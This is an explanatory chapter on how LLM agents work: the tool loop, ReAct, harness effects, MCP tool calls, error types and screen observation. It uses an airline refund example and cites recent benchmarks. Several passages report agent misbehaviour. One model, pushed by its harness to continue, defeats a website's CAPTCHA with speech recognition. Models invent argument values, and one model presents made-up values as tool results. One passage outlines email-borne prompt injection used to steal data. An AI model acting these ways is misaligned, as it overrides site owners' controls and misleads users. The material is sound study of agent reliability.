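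Single-turn use is the special case of this loop with one step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a process whose only state is the prompt and which ends after one response. Other papers define the symbols differently, but this doesn't change how the agent behaves. *Agent Lightning* (2025), for example, treats the model's entire input as the observation, which is convenient for training.

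The analogy is inexact in several ways. The harness has to turn the history into text for the model and turn the model's text back into an action. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) points out that both conversions lose information. A long history may not fit in the context window, so the harness cuts or summarises it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which the harness replaced 1,450 messages with three, reducing about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. The model can also write text that the harness cannot parse as an action.

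A language model also keeps no explicit belief state. Two histories with the same evidence in a different order or wording should lead to the same belief, but the model may respond to them differently. Chattopadhayay and Halder moved the belief into a separate program that computes the probabilities and gives the model only those. This improved results and consistency in two test environments. However, the program needs to know T and O in advance, and no airline has probabilities for everything a customer might mean.

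### The loop as an algorithm

```
history ← instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat up to MAX_STEPS times:
    output ← model(history, cut or summarised to fit the window)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                  # the model has stopped
    result ← run the tool call, with a time limit
    if the call failed: result ← error message
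    add result to history
return "step limit reached"            # the harness has stopped
```

The third line is the policy. On the seventh line, the agent changes the world or at least learns something about it. A question to the user also counts as a tool call here, and the user's reply is its result.

A real harness need not be much longer. The mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal, and its only tool is a command line. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a score of about 74% for it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects.

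Most runs should end because the model stops calling tools or calls a "finish" tool, though it can wrongly judge that the job is done. The environment can also end a run, as when the customer closes the chat. The step limit stops runs that would otherwise continue indefinitely, and developers set very different limits. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a comparison of coding harnesses, Vats and Golev (2026) limited every run to 15 minutes, and to 40 turns where the harness had such a setting. OpenHands, an open-source harness that Li and colleagues tested, allows 500 steps.

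It is hard to say in general when a run has gone on too long. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the median failed run on its programming tasks contained 1.6 to 2 times as much model output as the median successful one, which favours stopping early. But on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that successful runs took more model calls than failed ones in 17 of 20 combinations of model and harness, so a tight limit on calls would have cut off some successful runs.

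Some harnesses therefore look for signs of trouble as well as counting steps. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule stopped 55 runs in the experiments by Li and colleagues. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs had earned any credit.

Conversely, a harness can keep a run going when it should end. Li and colleagues describe a task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of them ended the run there, and the benchmark scored both runs as failures. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent the model a message telling it to continue. After two such messages, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version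 of the test and got through. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the website's owner presumably did not want an automated visitor to pass.

### ReAct

The loop does not specify what the model writes before it names an action. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. They enlarged the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible text. A piece of text from L, which they call a thought, does not change the world or return an observation. It is added to the history, so the model can use it in its next choice.

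"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" tested its method with Google's PaLM-540B, without changing the model's weights. The prompt contained a few worked examples written by people, and the model could use tools to search Wikipedia, find a phrase on a page and submit an answer. The tasks were to answer HotpotQA questions, which require several Wikipedia passages, and to judge whether claims from FEVER were true.

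| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |

ReAct gained about two points over acting alone, and on HotpotQA reasoning without tools scored higher than both. The methods differed more in their kinds of error than in their scores. In a sample that Yao and colleagues read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning only and none of those with ReAct. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning only, and the model frequently got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The best results came from combining ReAct with reasoning only, switching from one to the other when the first failed to give a confident answer.

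*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues from its experiments that ReAct's performance comes from how closely the worked examples resemble the task, rather than from alternating thoughts and actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting method, but it applies less to a model that no longer needs the examples.

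Yao and colleagues had already taken a step in that direction. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four methods when they relied on prompting, and the best after they trained the models on 3,000 successful runs. Developers have since trained models to reason before they act, so the pattern is now part of the model's ordinary output. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) builds it into the policy, which first draws a passage of reasoning yₜ and then an action that depends on it:

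yₜ ~ π(· | hₜ), then aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, yₜ)

The name has outlived the prompt. Researchers now often use "ReAct" for any plain loop with one model that plans and acts in turn.

### The airline request, step by step

A logged-in customer types, "Cancel my Friday flight and refund me." Most of the tool names below come from a version of the τ-bench airline in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026). The fare-rules tool, the bookings and the amounts are invented.

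| Step | Action | Observation | Effect on the airline's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_user_details (this customer) | Two bookings for Friday: AK71 at 07:10 and BR52 at 18:40 | None |
| 2 | ask_question (which of the two flights?) | The evening one | None |
| 3 | get_reservation_details (BR52) | Flex fare, $240, paid by card | None |
| 4 | get_fare_rules (Flex) | Refundable to the card until two hours before departure, less $30 | None |
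| 5 | ask_question (cancel BR52 for a refund of $210?) | Yes | None |
| 6 | cancel_reservation (BR52) | Booking cancelled, $210 sent to the card | **Cannot be undone** |

The model's seventh output is a message that confirms the cancellation. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Each action depends on an earlier observation. The agent had no reason to ask which flight before step 1, and it could not have known the sum in step 5 before step 4. After step 1, a model that reasons might write that two bookings fit the request and that the database does not show which one the customer means.

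Kaelbling and colleagues note that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the world, since most do a little of both. Asking the customer a question, for example, also takes up the customer's time. Step 6 still differs from the other steps, because the agent cannot undo it once the airline has resold the seat. If the agent looks up the wrong booking in step 3, it can look up the right one in step 4.

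If the agent had skipped step 2 and wrongly guessed the morning flight, the last observation would still have shown a cancelled booking and a refund. The agent could not have detected the error from that observation, because the error lies in the part of the hidden state that only the customer can see.

### What the model contributes and what the harness contributes

In the trace, the model chose to ask instead of guess, filled in the booking references, applied the fare rule and stopped. The harness supplied the tools and their descriptions, assembled the text that the model read at each step, ran the calls and returned the results. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) writes the agent as h(x; M, T), where h is the harness (not the history), x is the task, M is the model and T is the set of tools. The notation suggests an experiment that holds M and x fixed, changes h and measures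 how the success rate changes.

Li and colleagues did this with five models, four harnesses and three benchmarks. These are the success rates of three of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |

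Claude's success rate nearly halved from OpenHands to PI, while GPT's rose. Neither model did best in its own developer's harness. Claude's success rate was 49% in Claude Code, and GPT's was 56% in Codex. GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

Li and colleagues ran each task once and did not match all the settings, so small differences mean little. Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands is five tasks, which could easily be chance. Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to PI is 17 tasks, or about three standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that drop, but the experiment doesn't isolate which part of the harness caused it.

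Two runs from another benchmark show how the harness can make such a difference. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and in both PI and openJiuwen it started an image editor with a script that lacked the command to quit, so the editor stayed open, waiting for more input. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so the model received no further observation and the run failed at the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. The model then identified the missing quit command, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. PI's lack of a default limit does less harm to GPT-6 Astra, which sets its own limit on more than half of its commands in that harness.

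Other experiments have found much smaller effects from the harness. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Vats and Golev compared three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points, mostly too small to separate from chance. However, one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the harness for 1.5%.

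These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers compared. Ríos-García and colleagues used only two harnesses, both fairly plain loops, with models of very different ability. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, almost every combination solved more than 89% of the tasks, so a better harness could add little. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a larger effect in a study with more room for improvement, which tested three harnesses on questions that require web browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between harnesses, or by 14 if runs disrupted by a software fault count as failures. One of the harnesses, a plain loop, had a different web tool from the other two, so the tools may explain some of that gap.

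The evidence is mixed on whether harnesses matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores on a programming benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. That comparison mixes two versions of Opus, and scores near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ. Starace predicted smaller effects for stronger models but did not find them, and the large drop that Li and colleagues measured was for Claude Opus 5. A stronger model can work around more of a harness's faults, but it can't respond to an error message that the harness doesn't pass on.

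### Handing part of a task to a sub-agent

A tool in the loop above can be another agent. The model writes a tool call whose argument is a smaller task, and the harness starts a second loop with that task as its goal and a fresh history. When the second loop ends, its final message goes back to the first loop as an ordinary observation.

The main benefit is a shorter history. If the airline's fare rules run to forty pages, a sub-agent can read them and return one sentence, which keeps the rest out of the main agent's context window. The drawback is that each agent receives only what the other passes on. Suppose the airline waives the $30 fee for members of its loyalty scheme. If the main agent requests only the refund for a Flex fare, the sub-agent may leave out the waiver, and a member would lose $30. Reid and colleagues list this kind of information loss, along with misinterpretation, among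 the ways groups of agents fail.

Starace's results suggest that the benefit also depends on the model. One of the three harnesses divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. On the harder questions, this harness beat the plain loop for the Claude models, but not for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

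## How an agent acts through tools

In the airline example, the cancel_reservation tool both cancelled the booking and paid the customer. Suppose the airline moves the payment into a separate tool, issue_refund.

### One call from start to finish

The developer first describes the tool. The definition below uses the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The inputSchema part is written in JSON Schema, a notation for stating which fields a piece of data must have and what each may contain.

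```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay a refund for a cancelled booking. Call only after cancel_reservation has succeeded. Subtract any fee first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_reference": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_usd": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
      "method": { "type": "string", "enum": ["card", "voucher"] }
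    },
    "required": ["booking_reference", "amount_usd", "method"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The harness puts this definition into the context window, along with the airline's instructions and the definitions of the other tools. The model doesn't see a tool's code. It can tell two similar tools apart only by their developers' descriptions, as *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) points out. If the description above read "Handles refunds", the model would have to guess whether the tool also cancels the flight and whether it deducts the $30 fee.

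Once the customer has agreed to $210 and the cancellation has gone through, the model writes the call:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "booking_reference": "BR52", "amount_usd": 210, "method": "card" }
}
```

The harness parses this text and checks it against the schema. A call with no amount or with "cash" as the method fails the check. The harness or the payment system can then apply rules that the schema does not express, for example that the booking belongs to this customer and that the refund does not exceed the fare. If the call passes, the harness runs the function, using credentials that the model never sees, and adds the result to the history. It may shorten a long result first. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, cut results off at 8,000 characters.

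When a call fails, the wording of the error affects what the model can do next. For example, "Booking BR52 is still active; cancel it first" identifies the next step, unlike "Error 500". The current MCP specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. Protocol errors concern the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, and a model is less likely to be able to fix them. Tool execution errors come from the tool, and the specification recommends passing them to the model so that it can correct the call.

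### Why a valid call can still be wrong

A model writes a call token by token, like any other text, so it could leave out a bracket or invent a field. Constrained decoding prevents this. The software that runs the model converts the schema into a grammar. Before each draw, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call and gives all the others a probability of zero. With the same scores z and temperature T as in ordinary sampling, the probability of token i becomes

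pᵢ = mᵢ exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where mᵢ is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it does not. Right after "amount_usd":, for example, the model can start a number but not a word. Every finished call then fits the grammar. The guarantee does not cover a call that stops halfway because the model has reached its output limit, and providers often support only part of JSON Schema.

Constrained decoding can also cause a wrong payment when the schema lacks the correct option. Suppose the customer booked through a travel agency, and the airline's rules send such refunds to the agency, but the schema allows only "card" and "voucher". Without the constraint, the model might give "agency" a probability of 70%, "card" 24% and "voucher" 6%. The grammar removes "agency", so "card" rises to 80% and "voucher" to 20%. With either option, the call passes the schema check and the refund goes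 to the wrong place.

Required fields can cause a similar problem, because a model that has begun a call without knowing the booking reference must still write some string. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing details instead of asking the user. An ask_question tool lets the model ask for the reference, but the model has to choose that tool before it starts the refund call.

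A schema can specify an argument's form but usually can't ensure that it is correct. Refunds of $240 and $210 for BR52 are equally valid under the schema. In *EmailBench*, the email system accepted 92.1% of GPT-5's calls and 99.7% of Claude Opus 4.1's, but these figures don't show whether the arguments matched what the user wanted. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could find the item that a conversation referred to. Only 0.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tool calls produced an error, yet it found the right item just 51% of the time. In 89% of its failures, the right item never appeared in its search results because it ran the wrong searches or too few of them.

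### How models learn to use tools

Toolformer's training text kept only the tool calls that helped the model predict the words that followed. The researchers measured this with the model's loss, which is lower when the words are easier to predict. They kept a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result, and L⁻ is the lower of two other losses: with no call at all, and with the call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much the result has to help. In the sentence "A $240 fare less a $30 fee leaves $210", a calculator call just before "$210" would probably pass. This method needed few human examples, but because each call stood alone, it could not teach the model to respond to an error message.

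Developers now train models on whole trajectories that contain tool definitions, calls, results and a final answer. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce good trajectories, which may come from people or from other models. The loss counts only the set M of tokens that the model itself has to write:

L = − Σₜ∈M log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training examples include tool results, but the model isn't trained to predict them, because the harness supplies them at run time. A model trained to predict them might learn to write its own results. Sets of these examples can be very large. TOUCAN, from 2025, has 1.5 million synthetic examples made with real MCP tools.

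Other training data consists of pairs, a better response and a worse one to the same request. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. *TOUMAII* (2026) contains 4.5 million such pairs for tool calling, with errors that models made on their own. In one pair, a single argument value is slightly off. In another, the model gets a series of calls wrong because it misjudges the context, and in a third it does not call an available tool. Pairs with slightly wrong values are useful because a schema check would not catch the error.

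In reinforcement learning, the model can also encounter errors that never occur in the demonstrations. But if the reward depends only on the final result, the model may learn to make many unnecessary tool calls.

Training seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than the model's size does. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave models questions they could answer without tools, but left the tools available. Qwen2.5-72B answered 98% of them correctly and made no needless calls. Llama-3.1-70B, which is about the same size, called a tool on 78% of them and got only 9% right under the benchmark's rules, which require a direct answer. The comparison rules out size as the explanation, but it can't isolate the cause because the two models differ in more than their training for tool use.

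### Function calls, scripts and mouse clicks

An agent can do the same job through different kinds of action. Suppose an airline owes refunds to 300 passengers after a storm grounds their flight. Each refund takes one lookup and one payment, or about eight clicks and entries on the airline's staff website. The figures below are illustrative.

| Kind of action | Model outputs needed | What the model writes | What the model reads |
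|---|---|---|---|
| Single function calls | 600 | 600 calls | 600 results |
| Parallel function calls | 2 | 600 calls | 600 results |
| Code that calls the tools | 1 | One short script | One summary |
| Mouse and keyboard | About 2,400 | 2,400 clicks and entries | A view of the screen after each |

Making tool calls one at a time is slow, but it lets the agent use each result to choose its next step. If an agent is refunding several passengers and the fourth passenger's record shows a refund already paid, it can skip that passenger and find out why.

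With parallel calls, the model writes several requests in one output and the harness runs them together. This works well for lookups that don't depend on one another, such as fetching both of a customer's Friday bookings. It cannot work when one call needs the result of another, so the 300 payments have to wait for the 300 lookups. If some payments succeed and others fail, the agent has to work out which to repeat.

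In the third approach, the model writes a program that calls the tools as functions, with loops and conditions. Anthropic's *Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives one reason to do this, which is that every ordinary tool call requires a full pass through the model. A script avoids most of those passes and can keep intermediate results out of the context window. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) compared code with calls written as text or JSON across 17 models and reported success rates up to 20% higher with code. However, the model commits to a plan before it sees the data, so a script that omits the $30 fee makes 300 wrong payments before the model reads anything. The airline also needs a sandbox, a sealed-off place to run code that nobody has reviewed.

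Mouse and keyboard control lets an agent use software that has no tool interface. The model outputs actions such as "click at x = 812, y = 440" or "type BR52", and the harness carries them out. OpenAI built this ability into GPT-5.4, as VentureBeat reported at its launch. Working this way takes many more steps than calling a tool, and each step depends on reading the screen correctly, which the next section covers. A schema offers little protection, because a click on the wrong button still fits the schema. The harness can block any issue_refund payment above $500 by checking one argument, but to block the same payment made by clicking, it would have to interpret the screen.

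### The Model Context Protocol

Without a shared standard, connecting five agent products to twenty business systems could require a hundred separate connectors. With one, each product and system implements the standard once, for a total of 25 implementations. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to provide such a standard. Without it, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the model suggests a list of steps and the user becomes "its hands". By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

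MCP has three parts. The host is the application that the user works with, such as a coding agent. A server offers tools, and an airline might run one for its reservations database. Inside the host, a client handles the messages to and from each server. A tool call then goes as follows:

1. The client sends the server a tools/list request and gets back the tool definitions.
2. The host puts the definitions into the model's context window. Two servers may both offer a tool named "search", so the host should make the names distinct, for example by adding a prefix.
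3. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments.
4. The client sends a tools/call request with the name and arguments to the right server.
5. The server returns a result or an error, and the host passes it to the model.

The protocol fixes the form of the messages but does not dictate how the host presents tools to the user or the model.

The current version, dated 28 July 2026, made MCP stateless. Previously, client and server exchanged messages to open a session, which the server could keep track of. Now each request carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run. A server that needs to remember something between calls returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model includes in the next call. For example, a tool that opens a refund case might return "case_81". The Model Context Protocol developers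 found this better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools. The drawback is that the model has another string to copy correctly.

The new version also changes how a tool requests input during a call. The server returns a result marked "input_required" with its questions, and the client resends the original call with the answers. An airline could use this to have the customer confirm the $210 refund before issue_refund pays it. The maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

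### Choosing among hundreds of tools

MCP makes it easy to add tools, but long lists of tools cause two problems. First, the tool definitions use many tokens. Anthropic reports that the definitions of 50 or more MCP tools can take up over 100,000 tokens before the user types anything. Second, agents can confuse one tool with another. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy fell as the number of tools grew or as developers added tools with similar meanings. In one of these studies, accuracy clearly declined as the number of MCP tools increased from 1 to 11,100.

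The usual remedy is tool search. The model starts with a few core tools and a search function, and loads other definitions only when it needs them. *Harness Engineering* found several versions of this in the source code of coding agents. Claude Code has 43 tools but loads only some at the start. Codex ranks tools by how well the words in their definitions match the query. Hermes switches to search when the definitions from MCP servers and plug-ins would fill more than 10% of the context window. OpenCode has an experimental mode that replaces the whole MCP catalogue with one tool for running scripts. With OpenAI's *Tool search*, OpenAI can run the search, or developers can run it themselves when the catalogue depends on the customer or project.

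The companies' own tests show large savings:

| Test | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 85% fewer | 49% without search, 74% with it |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4, 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers | 47% fewer | Unchanged |

The Decoder and VentureBeat both reported the OpenAI result. The percentages are not comparable, because the companies used different tasks and catalogues. The newer model may simply have handled a long list better, in which case search mainly saved money, but the two tests aren't enough to establish this.

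Search can also miss the right tool. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a search system that works with six popular agent applications. The system's developers acknowledge that it may systematically miss badly described tools, and it has no way to detect this. If the airline had described issue_refund as "posts a credit to the ledger", a search for "refund" might not find it, and the agent could tell the customer that it cannot pay refunds.

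### Where tool calls go wrong

Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, break a tool call into three decisions: whether the request needs a tool, whether this tool can do the job, and whether the request contains enough information to fill in the arguments. An error in an early decision spoils the later ones. If the agent picks the wrong tool, it doesn't help that the arguments are perfect. After the call, the model still has to use the result correctly. That gives five classes of error:

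| Error | Airline example |
|---|---|
| No call when one is needed | The agent promises a refund without calling issue_refund |
| A needless call | The customer asks what "voucher" means, and the agent searches the bookings |
| The wrong tool | The customer wants a later flight, and the agent cancels the booking |
| Wrong arguments | The agent refunds $240 instead of $210 |
| A misread result | The tool returns "payment pending", and the agent tells the customer the money has arrived |

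*PluginEval* has 3,000 requests in Chinese for 63 tools. Of these, 2,500 need at least one tool, and the other 500 are traps that resemble tool requests but should not lead to a call. The first three columns of figures below are shares of the 2,500 requests, and the last is a share of the traps.

| Model | All correct | Missed a needed tool | Wrong arguments | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
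| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 18% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 34% | 17% | 33% |

"Missed a needed tool" includes cases where the model called a different tool instead, so this column combines two of the five classes. The models differ much more in how often they call the right tool than in how often they get the arguments wrong. For all five models, the most common argument error involved dates or times, occurring in 8% to 10% of requests. A customer who writes "my Friday flight" on a Thursday evening could cause this kind of error.

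These rates depend heavily on the mix of requests. Xu and colleagues also scored the models on an easier mix, where Claude's success rate rose to 82% and GPT-5.4's rate of needless calls fell from 33% to 4%. No model got more than 11% of the hardest requests right. All five models are older than the strongest models of late 2026. So the table is better evidence of which errors models make than of how often an agent would make them in ordinary use.

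*ToolFailBench* tests whether models call tools when they need to and use the results. Soni wrote 750 tasks in which a tool returns a value that contradicts what a model probably memorized, such as an altered share price, so that answers from memory can be detected. Another 250 questions need no tool. The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result faithfully on 86% of tasks, skipped the call on 12% and ignored the result on 2%. Two Llama models called tools almost indiscriminately. The other 17 models skipped between 12% and 29% of needed calls but ignored the result on at most 5.5% of tasks, so their main failure was not calling the tool. Ignored results were more common in finance. A stricter automatic check found that the median model left out the returned value on 12% of finance tasks, against under 1% in cybersecurity, perhaps because models have memorized share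 prices more strongly.

One small model, GLM-4-9B, made no proper tool calls. In several runs it still wrote its answers in the style of a tool report, with a source and plausible values, so a user who read only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

Those 17 models made needless calls on at most 1.6% of *ToolFailBench*'s no-tool questions, far below the 19% to 33% in *PluginEval*. The most likely reason is that *PluginEval*'s traps resemble requests a tool can handle, while *ToolFailBench*'s questions plainly need no tool; an airline's customers will send both kinds.

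Other benchmarks also find that models handle the form of a call better than its content. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios from tool specifications, produced fully correct arguments in only 42% of cases. Inaccurate values accounted for 223 of 360 argument failures, and wrong argument names for 11. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that wrong types and invented arguments were less common than wrong tools and redundant calls. Some models also err toward refusing and others toward acting. In the same benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Thinking had a refusal rate of 25% and a wrong-tool rate of 8%, while Grok 4's rates were 4% and 24%. An airline might prefer the more cautious model for refunds and the other for questions about baggage.

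### Tools that read and tools that write

A wrong lookup usually does less damage than a wrong cancellation or payment, so it helps if the harness can tell the tools apart. MCP lets a developer label a tool with four hints, which Model Context Protocol (2026) explains. They state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. The first three apply to the airline's tools like this:

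| Tool | Only reads | Deletes or overwrites | Safe to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_reservation_details | yes | no | yes |
| cancel_reservation | no | yes | yes, if a second cancellation has no effect |
| issue_refund | no | no | no |

The last column matters when a call times out. If the harness gets no response from issue_refund, the payment may still have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the customer $420. Developers can avoid this by adding a unique request number to the arguments, so that the payment system recognises a repeat and ignores it. None of the four hints covers whether an action can be undone. For example, issue_refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so it does not count as destructive, yet the airline may be unable to get the money back.

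An application can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It might run read-only tools automatically but show a confirmation box before a deletion. If a tool has no labels, the application is supposed to assume that it writes, that it may destroy data and that repeating it is unsafe. Many servers come without labels, and applications vary in how strictly they follow these cautious defaults. GitHub offers a mode that leaves out tools that can write data, and about 17% of its users turn it on.

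The labels do not enforce anything. A server can falsely label a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so a guarantee has to come from permissions, network controls or a sandbox. An airline that wants its enquiry agent never to pay refunds should not give it payment credentials.

Reading can also cause harm. A tool that searches email can bring in a message with hidden instructions from an attacker, and the model may follow them. If the agent can also read private data and send messages out, the attacker may be able to steal that data. The risk of a reading tool therefore depends on which other tools the agent has.

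## How an agent perceives its environment

An LLM agent perceives only what its harness puts into the context window. When the agent calls a tool, the harness adds the tool's text output. When the agent uses a website or desktop program made for people, the harness must first convert the screen into a form the model can read, and every method of conversion loses some information.

### One form, five observations

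Suppose the airline has no cancellation tool, so the agent has to cancel flight BR52 through the form on the airline's website. The customer can choose a $210 card refund or a $240 voucher, and the airline has preselected the voucher. A button labelled "Cancel" closes the form without cancelling the booking, while "Cancel flight" cancels it. A cookie notice covers the "Cancel flight" button.

The simplest observation is the text of the form:

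```
Cancel BR52, Friday 18:40
$210 to card   $240 voucher
Cancel   Cancel flight
```

Tools and terminals also return this kind of text. It is short and exact, so the model doesn't have to decipher any characters, but it doesn't show that the voucher is selected or which words are buttons.

The page's code includes both facts:

```html
<h2>Cancel BR52, Friday 18:40</h2>
<label><input type="radio" name="refund" value="card"> $210 to card</label>
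<label><input type="radio" name="refund" value="voucher" checked> $240 voucher</label>
<button type="button">Cancel</button>
<button type="submit">Cancel flight</button>
```

However, "checked" marks the option that was selected when the page loaded, and this code usually stays the same if the customer then switches to the card. A real page also contains scripts, styling and menus, which can make the code many times longer than the visible text.

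An accessibility tree is a shorter description that browsers build for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It lists each control with its role, name and current state, and the harness can add a reference number:

```
heading "Cancel BR52, Friday 18:40"
radio "$210 to card"               [1]
radio "$240 voucher"  (selected)   [2]
button "Cancel"                    [3]
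button "Cancel flight"             [4]
```

An accessibility tree depends on how carefully the website's developers labelled the page. An unlabelled button that shows only a picture of a dustbin may appear in the tree as a button with no name.

A screenshot shows what a person would see, including any cookie notice, and it works with any program with a graphical interface. But it leaves out whatever is further down the page, and the model has to read the words and find the controls itself. Some harnesses therefore draw a numbered box around each control before passing the screenshot to the model. The boxes can hide text on a crowded page, and the harness may fail to mark a control.

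| Observation | Shows that the voucher is selected | Shows which words are buttons | Shows that the notice covers a button | How the model can refer to "Cancel flight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | no | no | no | By its words |
| Page code | only as first loaded | yes | not directly | By its place in the code |
| Accessibility tree | yes | yes | usually not | By its number, 4 |
| Screenshot | yes | by their appearance | yes | By its coordinates |
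| Marked screenshot | yes | yes | yes | By its number |

The formats also differ in how many tokens they use. If a page's code takes 20,000 tokens and its accessibility tree takes 1,000, a context window of 200,000 tokens has room for ten such pages as code or 200 as trees. A harness can combine formats, for example by sending a screenshot with the tree. The model can then take the button's number from the tree and use the screenshot to determine that it has to close the cookie notice first.

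### From "press Cancel" to a click

Grounding means translating an intended action, such as "press Cancel", into a particular element or position on the screen. The model first has to work out which control is meant. On a form for cancelling a booking, for example, a button labelled exactly "Cancel" can be the wrong one because it keeps the booking.

With an accessibility tree or a marked screenshot, the model then only has to write the number 4. With a plain screenshot it has to write coordinates, and the harness often shrinks the image before the model sees it. The harness therefore has to scale the coordinates back up:

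x_screen = x_image × (screen width / image width)

Suppose an agent's screen is 2,560 by 1,440 pixels and the model receives a screenshot scaled down to 1,280 by 720. A "Cancel flight" button that is 40 pixels high on the screen is only 20 pixels high in the screenshot. If the model aims 12 pixels below the button's centre in the screenshot, the click lands 24 pixels below the centre on the screen, which is 4 pixels outside the button. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, but a missed click may return only another screenshot that looks the same as the last one, so the model has to detect that nothing happened.

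Developers train models specifically to act from screenshots. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that combines programming with computer use, cites UI-TARS, a 2025 system, as an example. Grounding benchmarks typically count a click as correct if it lands inside the target's outline. Computer-use benchmarks score whole tasks, so they also test planning and recovery from errors. According to Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark. The score doesn't separate failures caused by misplaced clicks from those caused by choosing the wrong action.

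### What models misread

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. When it had to get all four variants right four times each, its score fell to 92.4%.

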